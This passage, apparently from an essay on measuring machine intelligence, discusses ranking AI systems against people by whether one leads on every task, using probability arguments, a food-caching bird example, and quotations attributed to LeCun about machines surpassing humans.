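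One system can be ranked above another if it leads on every task, but this quickly becomes rare as tasks are added, unless abilities are correlated. If results on different tasks were unrelated, one or the other of two evenly matched systems would lead on all of three tasks a quarter of the time, but on all of ten only about 0.2% of the time. A strong general factor makes a lead on every task much more likely. Two language models from different years are therefore easier to rank this way than a model and a person.

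The ranking also depends on which tasks are on the list. People are better than birds at most mental tasks we can think of, but perhaps few people could match the birds that hide food in many places and find it again months later. A single such task is enough to prevent the ranking. Someone who cares only about the ability to build things or predict events could leave it out. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* proposes limiting the comparison to abilities that matter for changing the world. That seems reasonable for judging how powerful a machine might become, though people will disagree about what belongs on the list.

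LeCun could accept a ranking of this kind. He denies that general intelligence exists, but *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". If they do, they will have surpassed people in the sense that mattered to Kurzweil, and we could say so without assigning an IQ to either people or machines.
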